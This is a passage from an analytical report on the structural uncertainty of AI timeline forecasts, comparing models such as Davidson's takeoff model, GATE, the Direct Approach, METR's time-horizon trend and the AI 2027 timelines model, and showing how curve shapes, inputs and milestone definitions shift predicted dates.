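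Research also needs things other than labour, such as computation for experiments. Models like Davidson's usually combine the inputs with a function that economists call constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights it is

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour, both human and artificial, K is all other inputs, and ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. L and K are interchangeable when ρ = 1. Unlimited labour gives unlimited research if ρ is positive, but if ρ is negative, the other inputs limit how much research labour can produce. With ρ at −0.5, for example, infinitely many AI researchers would only quadruple R.

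The next table shows how much this matters if AI labour grows in proportion to S, the other inputs stay fixed and software initially improves at a continuous rate of 70% a year. It uses λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.32, both from the growth model GATE, described below.

| ρ | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate after a thousandfold improvement | Years to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 92% | 9.5 |
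| 0 | 70% | 31% | 15 |
| −0.5 | 70% | 13% | 23 |

The three rows start at the same speed, so a forecaster who knew only the current rate of progress couldn't tell which row applied. In one row the feedback loop accelerates, and in another it fades.

A simulation can draw ρ from a range of values, but the sign of ρ also determines part of the model's structure, because it determines whether there is a bottleneck. The exponent that separates exponential from superexponential growth has a similar dual role. If the whole range for ρ lies below zero, as it does for the similar parameter in GATE, every run has a bottleneck. Whether a model covers this structural uncertainty therefore depends on where the modeller ends the range. The change at zero is less abrupt in practice than in the limit, because at ρ = −0.1 the ceiling is about a thousandfold and would hardly matter for a long time.

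Davidson's median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* says he predicted that the last stretch, from 20% of jobs to 100%, would take about three years. Nothing in a model without the feedback would make that stretch quick. Epoch AI warns that purely extrapolative models like its own can overstate the chance of very long timelines.

### Adding an economy

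*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) joins a compute-based model to a model of economic growth. The share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. By default, it starts rising at about 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP and reaches 100% at 10³⁶·⁵. A hypothetical planner divides the world's output each year among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and hardware and software research to make people as well off as possible over time. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computation.

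GATE also allows a trade-off between the compute used to train a system and the compute used to run it. At the default settings, using 100,000 times as much compute to run a system has about the same effect as using 300 times as much to train it.

GATE uses the same kind of function as above to combine tasks in the economy, and its ρ must lie between −5 and −0.2. Suppose AI supplied unlimited labour for half of all tasks while human workers stayed in their old jobs. The economy's total labour input would rise by 15% at ρ = −5, almost triple at the default of −0.65, and grow 32-fold at −0.2. The default comes from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the US economy, not of how easily one task replaces another.

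In GATE, AI does no research and speeds it up only by making the economy richer. Erdil and colleagues explain that letting AI raise productivity more generally would, for many input values, make growth go to infinity in finite time, which their method can't easily handle. This is part of the reason they left out the main mechanism of Davidson's model. They think this omission may make GATE underestimate economic effects, while leaving out shortages of training data may make its dates too early.

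Erdil and colleagues provide presets with low, median and high input values, but the paper does not turn them into a probability distribution over dates. An optional uncertainty feature gives the planner up to 20 possible curves relating computation to automation. The true curve always reaches full automation, so the feature shows only how the planner's doubts about full automation would affect investment.

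The default results are also hard to treat as forecasts. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, about a hundred times the model's starting point of $200 billion a year. The announcement lists this as unrealistic. *Epoch Impact Report 2025* lists calibration against real data as work still to do.

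### A forecast with very little mechanism

Davidson had earlier tried almost the opposite approach. His *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) estimates how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) would seem to someone who knew little more than that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 without success.

Treat each year as a trial, and let *p* be the chance of success in the first one. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(1/p + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

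m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

Davidson preferred a *p* of about 1/300, which he based on comparisons with other ambitious research goals. With that value, after 64 years without success, the chance of success in the next 16, up to 2036, is 16/379, or about 4%. A *p* of 1/100 gives 9%, and 1/1,000 gives 1.5%.

Davidson counted attempts by calendar year, and also by growth in research effort and in training computation. Research effort and computation have both been rising quickly, so counting by them puts more attempts before 2036 and raises the probability. After weighting the different ways of counting, he estimated a probability of 8% by 2036 (plausible range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (5% to 35%).

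The choice of what to count is structural, and Davidson assigned explicit weights to the options. But all the versions assume that a record of failure is the main evidence. He offered the result as a starting point for people to revise in light of more specific evidence, so its low numbers don't directly contradict the compute-based models. They do show how much of the confidence in those models' forecasts comes from assuming that a computation threshold exists.

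### Sorting out the differences

Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla collected earlier forecasts in a 2023 literature review for Epoch AI, before Davidson's takeoff report and the Direct Approach came out. Sarma and colleagues cite the review to support the point that forecasts are hard to compare when they define AGI differently. The newer models are hard to compare for the same reason.

| Model | Milestone | Published result |
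|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | One transformative training run becomes affordable | 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052, 78% by 2100 |
| Semi-informative priors, 2021 | AGI | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
| Davidson's takeoff model, 2023 | AI can do all cognitive tasks | Median 2043 |
| Direct Approach, May 2023 | AI writing that passes for expert work becomes affordable | Median 2036, 70% by 2050 |
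| Direct Approach, January 2024 | The same | 10% by 2025, 50% by 2029, 90% by 2084 |
| GATE, 2025 | AI can do all tasks in the economy | No distribution over dates |

The two Direct Approach rows show how much new inputs can change a model's median. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the original median as 2036. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its 80% range for annual growth in spending from 34–91% to 146–246%, because it switched to the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the very largest. It also revised the rate of algorithmic progress. The median is now seven years earlier, with most of the equations unchanged.

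Even this comparison is imperfect, because Epoch AI had changed its adjustment for the upper limit in July, and until January 2024 it scaled the probabilities so that transformative AI always arrived by 2100. Removing that scaling moves the median later, so the other changes must have moved it earlier by more than seven years.

Updated inputs had a larger effect on Davidson's model, where Crox's corrected growth rates moved the median from 2043 to 2030. Earlier compute-based forecasts shifted too. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with brains in 1988 and predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040.

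The choice of milestone can matter as much. GATE's default settings put 5.9 orders of magnitude of effective compute between the first new automation and the last. At the two growth rates in Alexander's retrospective, 10.7-fold and 3.6-fold a year, that increase takes about 6 or 11 years. Choosing a different milestone can therefore move a forecast by that much without changing any equation. The effect is far bigger in surveys of AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues report medians from the same survey of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

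Running the same inputs through different equations would isolate the effect of structure. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament came close by putting superforecasters' answers into two models. The biological anchors model produced a median of about 2090, while the Direct Approach produced a 53% chance by 2070, which puts its median at least 20 years earlier. The gap isn't purely structural, because the forecasters supplied only some of the inputs and each model kept its own defaults for the rest. But much of it probably arises because the biological anchors model bases its compute requirement on brains and the Direct Approach bases its requirement on text.

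The same exercise compared the model's output with what the forecasters believed. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while their inputs to the model implied 53%. The experts in the tournament gave 16%, while their inputs implied 65%. If the forecasters meant their answers, putting ranges on the inputs can't explain gaps this large. They may have doubted that enough computation would produce transformative AI, had a more demanding idea of "transformative", or possibly never worked out what their trend forecasts implied. The first explanation is structural doubt, and it would be larger than any difference between the compute-based models.

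### What a few related models can show

The distance between published models is a poor estimate of structural uncertainty because the models share many methods and estimates. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a later model in the same family, notes that Davidson's model and GATE both took their training requirement from the biological anchors method. GATE also uses Davidson's estimate of the returns to hardware research and his method for estimating the limits of chips.

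The people who built these models are also connected. Cotra and Davidson worked for the same foundation. Epoch AI built the Direct Approach and GATE, and according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, it also coded Davidson's model and ran his simulations. Barnett, who criticised Cotra's fixed inputs in 2022, helped develop both the Direct Approach and GATE.

A simple calculation shows the effect of shared assumptions. Suppose each model's median misses the truth by an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two models have correlation *r*. The expected variance among the models is then

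(1 − r) × σ²

Errors that all the models share shift their estimates in the same direction, so they don't show up as disagreement. The medians of Cotra's model, Davidson's and the first Direct Approach are 2052, 2043 and 2036, with a standard deviation of 8 years. If the correlation between the models' errors were 0.75, the typical error would be about 16 years. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows the correlation and part of the 8 years comes from differences in inputs and milestones. Still, adding a fourth or fifth model of the same kind would do little to reveal the shared error.

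Existing models also cover only a few of the possible structures. Erdil and colleagues list seven kinds of structural simplification in GATE, including omitting data as an input, using a single planner in place of competing companies, and fixing the list of tasks. Even if each were only a yes-or-no choice, GATE would have 128 possible versions.

One item on the list calls the threshold idea itself into question. Effective compute is a single number, but some training steps have to happen one after another, and adding chips won't speed them up. Erdil and colleagues cite work suggesting that this could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. At GATE's default settings, full automation needs a physical training run of about 10³⁰ FLOP, even with software efficiency at its ceiling of 10,000 times today's level and the largest possible boost from runtime compute. Even if all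 of GATE's growth rates are correct, the model could still leave out an obstacle like this.

Sarma and colleagues found no systematic attempts by independent researchers to reproduce the results of Cotra's model or Davidson's, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. A review posted with *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* calls Davidson's work "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff", which suggests that few people have built competing models.

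The published documents contain the kind of problems that outside checks would catch. In August 2023 Epoch AI fixed a bug that had given a small percentage of simulations extremely low requirements. The technical appendix still lists the old range for spending growth. GATE's appendix gives the default limit on software improvement as 10,000-fold in a table and 100,000-fold in the text. None of these problems necessarily changes a median much, but the bug affected the tail of the distribution that would have most interested readers looking for early dates.

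Sarma and colleagues recommend that outsiders replicate the main models, test how sensitive they are and construct scenarios in which the predictions fail. They also want someone to document all the models' assumptions in one place, and funders to pay for competing models with different structures. The organisations doing this should be independent of the companies whose future they are forecasting. Of these proposals, competing models seem the most valuable for addressing structural uncertainty, because replication would find mistakes in existing equations but wouldn't produce one that nobody has considered.

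Their own report has a similar weakness. Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of it, while the human researchers directed the work, checked facts and citations, and revised the text. The researchers saw no systematic bias from the language models' errors, but acknowledge that these models may share blind spots. They also argue that because surveys, prediction markets and compute models are independent methods, the evidence is stronger when all three move towards earlier dates. Elsewhere, however, they warn that forecasters share social networks and can make correlated errors. The finding about replication is less affected by these problems, since anyone can check it by looking for the replications.

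## What happens to a trend forecast when the shape of the curve is in doubt?

Trend forecasts need only a series of measurements to extend, not an estimate of how much computation transformative AI requires. The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and tracks how their time horizons have grown. Several people have now fitted different curves to METR's data, so it is possible to compare the curve's effect on the forecast date with the effect of everything else.

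### From timed tasks to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as guessing which of four files contains a password, take a person a second or two, and the longest take up to 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable times.

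Each AI then attempted each task about eight times. To summarise the results, the METR team fitted a logistic curve, which here falls from nearly 1 on very short tasks to nearly 0 on very long ones:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The length of the task is *t*, and each AI has its own *h* and β. *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon, the task length at which its probability of success is one half. β describes how sharply that probability falls as tasks get longer. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 (April 2025) had one of 110 minutes.

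Finally, the team plotted the logarithm of *h* against release date for 12 leading AIs and drew a straight line through the points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and on the fitted line *h* doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. To get an interval for the doubling time, the team drew a random sample of task families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at each task, and recalculated everything. Over 10,000 repetitions, 95% of the doubling times fell between 166 and 240 days.

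Extending the line gave a date of about mid-2029 for a one-month horizon, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 working hours. The 80% interval was about two years wide and began in mid-2028. (They give its end as mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another.)

### What the interval covers

The team also tested how sensitive the date was by varying the sample of tasks, the attempts and the AIs, changing some settings of the logistic fit, and adding random errors to the human times. The date moved fairly little, because very few of these variations produced a doubling time much longer than eight months. But every variation kept a single straight line from 2019 onwards.

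When METR fitted the trend using only AIs from 2024 and 2025, the line was steeper and put about half the probability in late 2026 and 2027. METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the change at about two and a half years and warned of possible "substantial model error". The choice of which years to include therefore moved the central date by more than the full width of the 80% interval. METR had low confidence in the steeper line because it was based on only seven AIs.

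Kwa and colleagues wrote that the sensitivity analysis leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, and that these account for most of their uncertainty. By their account, then, the two-year interval covers the smaller part of their uncertainty.

The later measurements allow an early check. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. AIs soon exceeded the range that this suite could measure reliably, too. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the plot ended there.

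It has since resumed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

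A one-month horizon (167 hours) is just over two doublings from a 40-hour week. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, an AI would reach it around the middle of 2027, a year before the 80% interval begins. Even at the old pace of one doubling every 207 days, it would get there in early 2028. The steeper line that the team distrusted now looks like the better forecast, though the new tasks may not be comparable with the old ones. A single miss also would not discredit an 80% interval, which should miss one time in five.

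### Four curves through the same points

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tried other shapes. He replaced METR's two-step calculation with a single model of a kind that educational testers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the AIs are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of its human time, plus a random amount, since tasks of the same length can differ a great deal. An AI's ability depends on its release date, in one of four ways:

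- **Linear:** ability rises at a constant rate. The time horizon then grows exponentially, as in METR's own trend, with a doubling time of 4.3 months on the 2026 data.
- **Quadratic:** ability rises at an increasing rate, which makes the horizon grow superexponentially.
- **Power law:** ability can speed up or slow down, depending on an exponent.
- **Saturating:** ability follows an S-curve and levels off.

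All four fit about equally well. Moss scored each on how well it predicted results he had left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about six points. The average squared errors of the predicted probabilities were nearly identical too.

The fitted exponent in the power law implies accelerating growth, so within that family the data don't support a slowdown. But the saturating curve does slow down, and it fits just as well. Whether growth seems to be slowing therefore depends on which family of curves the analyst chooses. Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a definite date. His estimate of that date was the same after seeing the data as before.

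That last result matters because there is a theoretical case for such a curve. An AI that could do every task a human expert can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the long-run trend must be faster than exponential if anyone builds such an AI. Their argument is a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it doesn't help predict when.

The curves differ far more in the future than in the past. Moss calculated when each curve would reach a horizon of 125 years, a threshold that AI Futures Project has used for its Automated Coder. The standard deviations in this table are normal approximations, calculated by dividing the width of each 95% interval by 3.92.

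| Curve | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 | 0.6 years |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 | 0.9 years |
| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 | 1.0 years |
| Equal mixture of these three | December 2030 | June 2028 to May 2033 | 1.4 years |
| Saturating | Almost never | | |

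Draper's variance formula adds the average variance within the three curves, 0.77 years squared, to the variance between their means, 1.25 years squared. The total is 2.02, so the mixture's standard deviation is 1.4 years. About 62% of the variance lies between the curves.

The effect on coverage is larger than one would expect from those figures. If someone found the three curves equally believable but published the linear curve's 95% interval, that interval would contain only about 39% of their probability.

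Doubt about the curve's shape accounts for more of the total uncertainty the further ahead the forecast looks, because curves that match on past data take time to diverge. For a one-month horizon, Moss's mean dates are September 2028 (linear), November 2027 (quadratic) and January 2028 (power law). The same calculation gives the mixture a standard deviation of about half a year, compared with 0.3 years for the linear curve alone, and differences between the curves account for 47% of the variance.

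### Any weight on a plateau

Adding the saturating curve to the mixture with a weight of 5% gives a probability of nearly 5% that the horizon never reaches 125 years. The arrival date then has no mean or standard deviation. The 95% interval has no upper end once the weight passes 2.5%, and the 80% interval loses its upper end at 10%. With equal weight on all four curves, the chance of never reaching 125 years is about 25%, and the median arrival date moves from November 2030 to autumn 2031.

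METR does not fit a curve with a ceiling because it has seen no sign of growth slowing down. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to trust any particular estimate, but it doesn't justify giving a plateau no probability.

Kwa and colleagues similarly argued against fitting any more complicated curve. With 12 AIs and an exponential that already explained at least 96% of the variation, they thought extra parameters would probably fit noise. That seems right for choosing a single trend line. But they also accepted that large uncertainty may be appropriate in a long-term forecast, and said they preferred to discuss the factors that might change the trend without quantifying them.

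The data since Moss's analysis count against a low ceiling. His saturating curve almost never reached one month. The horizon has since reached a working week and is still doubling every 3.6 months, so a ceiling just above the early-2026 level is hard to believe. The new data do not test a ceiling at several months or years.

### Would more data settle the shape?

Thomas Kwa replied to Moss that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, while Moss had used only the newer set. Kwa expected some of the curves to fit the earlier years badly, and guessed that the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. If so, the range of plausible dates would shrink towards the later end.

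Moss then refitted the curves to all the data. The scores now differed by only about three points, so the curves were harder to tell apart on the longer series. The data also had a visible kink around 2024 that no single smooth curve matched well. Moss thought a line with a break might do better, but he didn't fit one. He also doubted that AIs from 2019 have much bearing on the next few years.

A smooth accelerating curve implies that doublings will keep getting shorter, while a line with one break implies that something changed once and that the new pace may hold. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation and developers can no longer expand it so quickly. Tenfold a year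 is one doubling every 3.6 months, and the pace had not yet slowed in November 2026. Going back to a doubling time of 207 days would lengthen the remaining wait by almost 90%, whatever the threshold.

Moss's "month" seems to be a calendar month of about 720 hours, which matters when comparing that pace with his curves. At one doubling every 4.3 months, an AI with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025, METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, would reach 167 hours in September 2027 and 720 hours in June 2028. The second date is much closer to Moss's linear date of September 2028. Extending November's figures to 720 hours gives about February 2028, which is close to the mean of the power law and slightly before the start of the linear curve's 95% interval. This is mild evidence for acceleration, and it comes from a new set of tasks whose lengths are partly guesswork.

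Other evidence for acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. This feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research, is the mechanism that would make a trend superexponential.

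Time horizons don't show a change of that size. A twofold speedup would have cut the doubling time from about four months to two, but the reported figure is 3.6 months. The two findings can both be right, because the assessment used a different index of capability and looked at a single company. Whether a forecaster finds that progress is accelerating therefore depends on the measure. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the assessment's estimate.

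Kwa (2026), in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, agrees that the curve's shape matters a great deal for distant thresholds. One parameter in AI Futures Project's model sets how quickly the doublings get easier. He notes that changing this parameter can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on the parameter.

### Errors in the level cost less

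Much of the criticism of METR's plot concerns the measured horizons rather than their growth. Errors in the horizons are often large, but they have a limited effect on forecast dates. With a constant doubling time, the horizon affects the date only through its logarithm, as the threshold did in the small model of *d* and *H*. If an AI's true horizon is half the measured one, it needs one more doubling, however far away the threshold is. An error in the doubling time multiplies the whole wait. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the AI o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of a month, which means a wait of 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years to that wait, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

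The level is uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. But the interval's elevenfold range is only three and a half doublings, or 15 months at 4.3 months per doubling.

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026), a note for METR, examines where the uncertainty comes from by refitting the results with about ten other curves relating success to task length. Most of these curves lowered the horizons of recent AIs, partly because AIs occasionally fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve must be shallower to fit those failures, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When Barry altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its measured horizon fell from 12 hours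 to 9, even though its performance had improved.

Reasonable analysis choices mostly gave horizons within METR's published intervals, largely because those intervals are so wide. Barry thinks the mix of tasks matters more than any choice of analysis. Sampling a different mix often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out METR's public tasks cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, mostly because this removed a handful of machine-learning tasks on which it had scored highly.

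The human times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

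The next table converts these errors into dates, using a constant doubling time of 4.3 months. The row on repository maintainers comes from a small test by Kwa and colleagues, in which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix software problems as the people who maintained the code.

| Source of doubt | Effect on the horizon | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Other success curves (Barry) | Up to 35% lower | Up to 3 months |
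| Leaving out public tasks, for Claude Opus 4.6 (Barry) | 40% lower | 3 months |
| Mix of tasks (Barry) | Factor of 2 either way | 4 months either way |
| Systematic error in human times (ErnestScribbler) | Factor of 2.3 either way | 5 months either way |
| Calendar month or working month | Factor of 4.3 | 9 months |
| Maintainers' times instead of contractors' | Factor of 5 to 18 | 10 to 18 months |
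| Quadratic curve instead of linear, 125-year horizon (Moss) | None today | 31 months |

This comparison assumes that the error is the same for short and long tasks. An error that varies with task length changes the slope of the trend line. Kwa and colleagues found such an error when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 AIs on METR's own tasks. Experts had estimated the human times by imagining an engineer who already knew the code, and their estimates for the easiest problems were much too low. When the team timed contractors on four problems from the "under 15 minutes" group, the contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the times for only the easy problems made the weaker AIs look worse than they were, which exaggerated the growth.

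METR's main series could contain a similar error at the recent end. In a comment on Moss's analysis, Barry said that people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions. If researchers consistently overestimate or underestimate how long the rest take people, the recent part of the trend is too steep or too shallow. Kwa reports that a colleague warned METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 for this reason. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which can't be tested with the public data.

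### Is the 80% correction worth only a year?

Moss's other main claim was that METR had overstated what AIs can do reliably. He distinguishes two meanings of an 80% time horizon. The typical horizon is the task length at which an AI has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which the AI succeeds at 80% of attempts across all tasks of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because very hard tasks lower the success rate more than very easy ones raise it, and it is the one that matters to someone giving an AI an arbitrary task. Moss estimated that the two differ by roughly a factor of ten, and wrote that correcting for this would change timelines by no more than about a year.

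His own table gives a larger shift for the linear curve:

| Curve | One-month horizon, typical to marginal | 125-year horizon, typical to marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | February 2029 to October 2030 (20 months) | December 2032 to August 2034 (20 months) |
| Quadratic | February 2028 to January 2029 (11 months) | February 2030 to December 2030 (10 months) |
| Power law | April 2028 to June 2029 (14 months) | September 2030 to September 2031 (12 months) |

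The claim is about right for the two accelerating curves and wrong for the linear one. Counting doublings also gives the linear figure. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss gives a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, a ratio of 26. At 4.3 months per doubling, the 4.7 doublings in that ratio take 20 months. A factor of exactly ten would take 14 months.

On a linear trend, an error in level shifts the forecast by the same 20 months at both thresholds. On an accelerating curve, later doublings are quicker, so making up the same gap takes less time. The size of the shift therefore depends partly on the shape of the curve.

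METR's statisticians disputed the size of the gap. Kwa answered Moss that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition, because its logistic curve covers every task of a given length, hard or easy. Moss withdrew his statement that METR had calculated the typical figure, but he didn't accept that it had calculated the marginal one either. For the newest AI in Moss's analysis, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's was 110 minutes under the typical definition and 5 under the marginal. Barry's own similar model gave 80% horizons about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty, which would make the marginal figure too low. The difference between 42 minutes and 5 corresponds to 13 months on the linear trend, and Barry's result would bring the date forward by about four months. Moss thought that the 80%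 figures depended mostly on prior assumptions.

### Does an hour of human time always mean the same thing?

Every curve so far is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to human time with a flexible rising curve fitted to the data.

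The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for AIs, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. To check that they weren't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on task families they had left out of the fit. Their two models beat the best version of METR's method on all 12 accuracy measures. For some AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

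Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their models also estimate each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and once rescaled, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). They suggest that METR's plot may have been tracking a general ability, labeled in hours. The recent trend still holds because the flat stretch is short, but the meaning of a point much further up the axis is less certain.

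The old suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it provides no evidence of how difficulty rises beyond that length. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why each doubling of task length should keep adding the same amount of difficulty. Suppose ability keeps growing at the rate that now produces a doubling every 4.3 months, and the threshold is ten doublings beyond 30 hours, or about 15 working years. If each further doubling in length adds as much difficulty as before, getting from 30 hours to the threshold takes 3.6 years. It takes 1.8 years if each adds half as much, and 7.2 years if each adds twice as much. The data up to 30 hours would be identical in all three cases. Moss's four curves describe how ability changes over time, so a mixture of them doesn't include this uncertainty about difficulty.

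Long tasks may differ from METR's, which are self-contained and can be scored by a computer. Kwa points out that most projects lasting months require collaboration. He also asks what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that the AI can replace a person on a three-year project, with a manager's usual feedback, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks that would distinguish the two.

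Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of a slowdown on less tidy work. They scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear success criteria or a changing environment. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, but AIs had improved just as quickly on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. This is some evidence that messiness affects how well AIs perform but not how quickly they improve. The evidence is limited because no task scored above 8 out of 16, and the team thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

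The November update begins to fill that gap, with mixed first results. Besides the longer tasks, METR tried some that depend on judgement. It asked AIs to design new evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend continues on work that a computer can check, but other work has not yet been measured enough times to fit any curve.

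## How much did structure matter in the AI 2027 forecast and its successor?

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI takes over all coding at the leading company in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence within about a year. The forecasters published a timelines model with the scenario in April 2025 to explain why 2027 was plausible. An outside critic then criticized the model in detail, the forecasters responded in detail, and by the end of the year they had replaced it. They measured the effects of many of the changes separately, so this case shows better than most how far a forecast date moves when someone changes the equations or inputs or fixes a bug.

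### Two routes to a superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI that the company could run, using 5% of its computing budget, in 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The forecast assumes no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply disruption.

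Their first method extends METR's time horizon trend to the level a superhuman coder would need. These are Lifland's inputs:

| Input | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | None |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
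| Lead of companies' internal AIs over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |
| Speed-up of algorithmic research from a superhuman coder | 8.5 times | 2.5 to 40 times |

Lifland also gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to subexponential growth. In a superexponential run each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in a subexponential run it takes 10% more. Jurkovic used similar weights but thought a horizon of only 1.5 months would be enough.

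The second method, which Lifland trusted more, starts with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AIs would match the best humans on it, then added the time needed to cross seven gaps between the benchmark and real work. In Lifland's estimates, handling much longer tasks takes 18 months. The other six gaps, such as working in large codebases or without outside feedback, add 24.5 months. The simulation draws the times for the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, because if one gap turns out to be hard, the others probably will too.

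Both methods assume that AI speeds up AI research before the milestone is reached. They measure the progress needed in months at the 2024 pace, with half of that progress coming from better algorithms and half from more computation. AI accelerates only the algorithmic half, so if it multiplies the pace of that half by *m*, overall progress runs at (1 + m)/2 times the 2024 pace. With Lifland's medians, *m* rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives.

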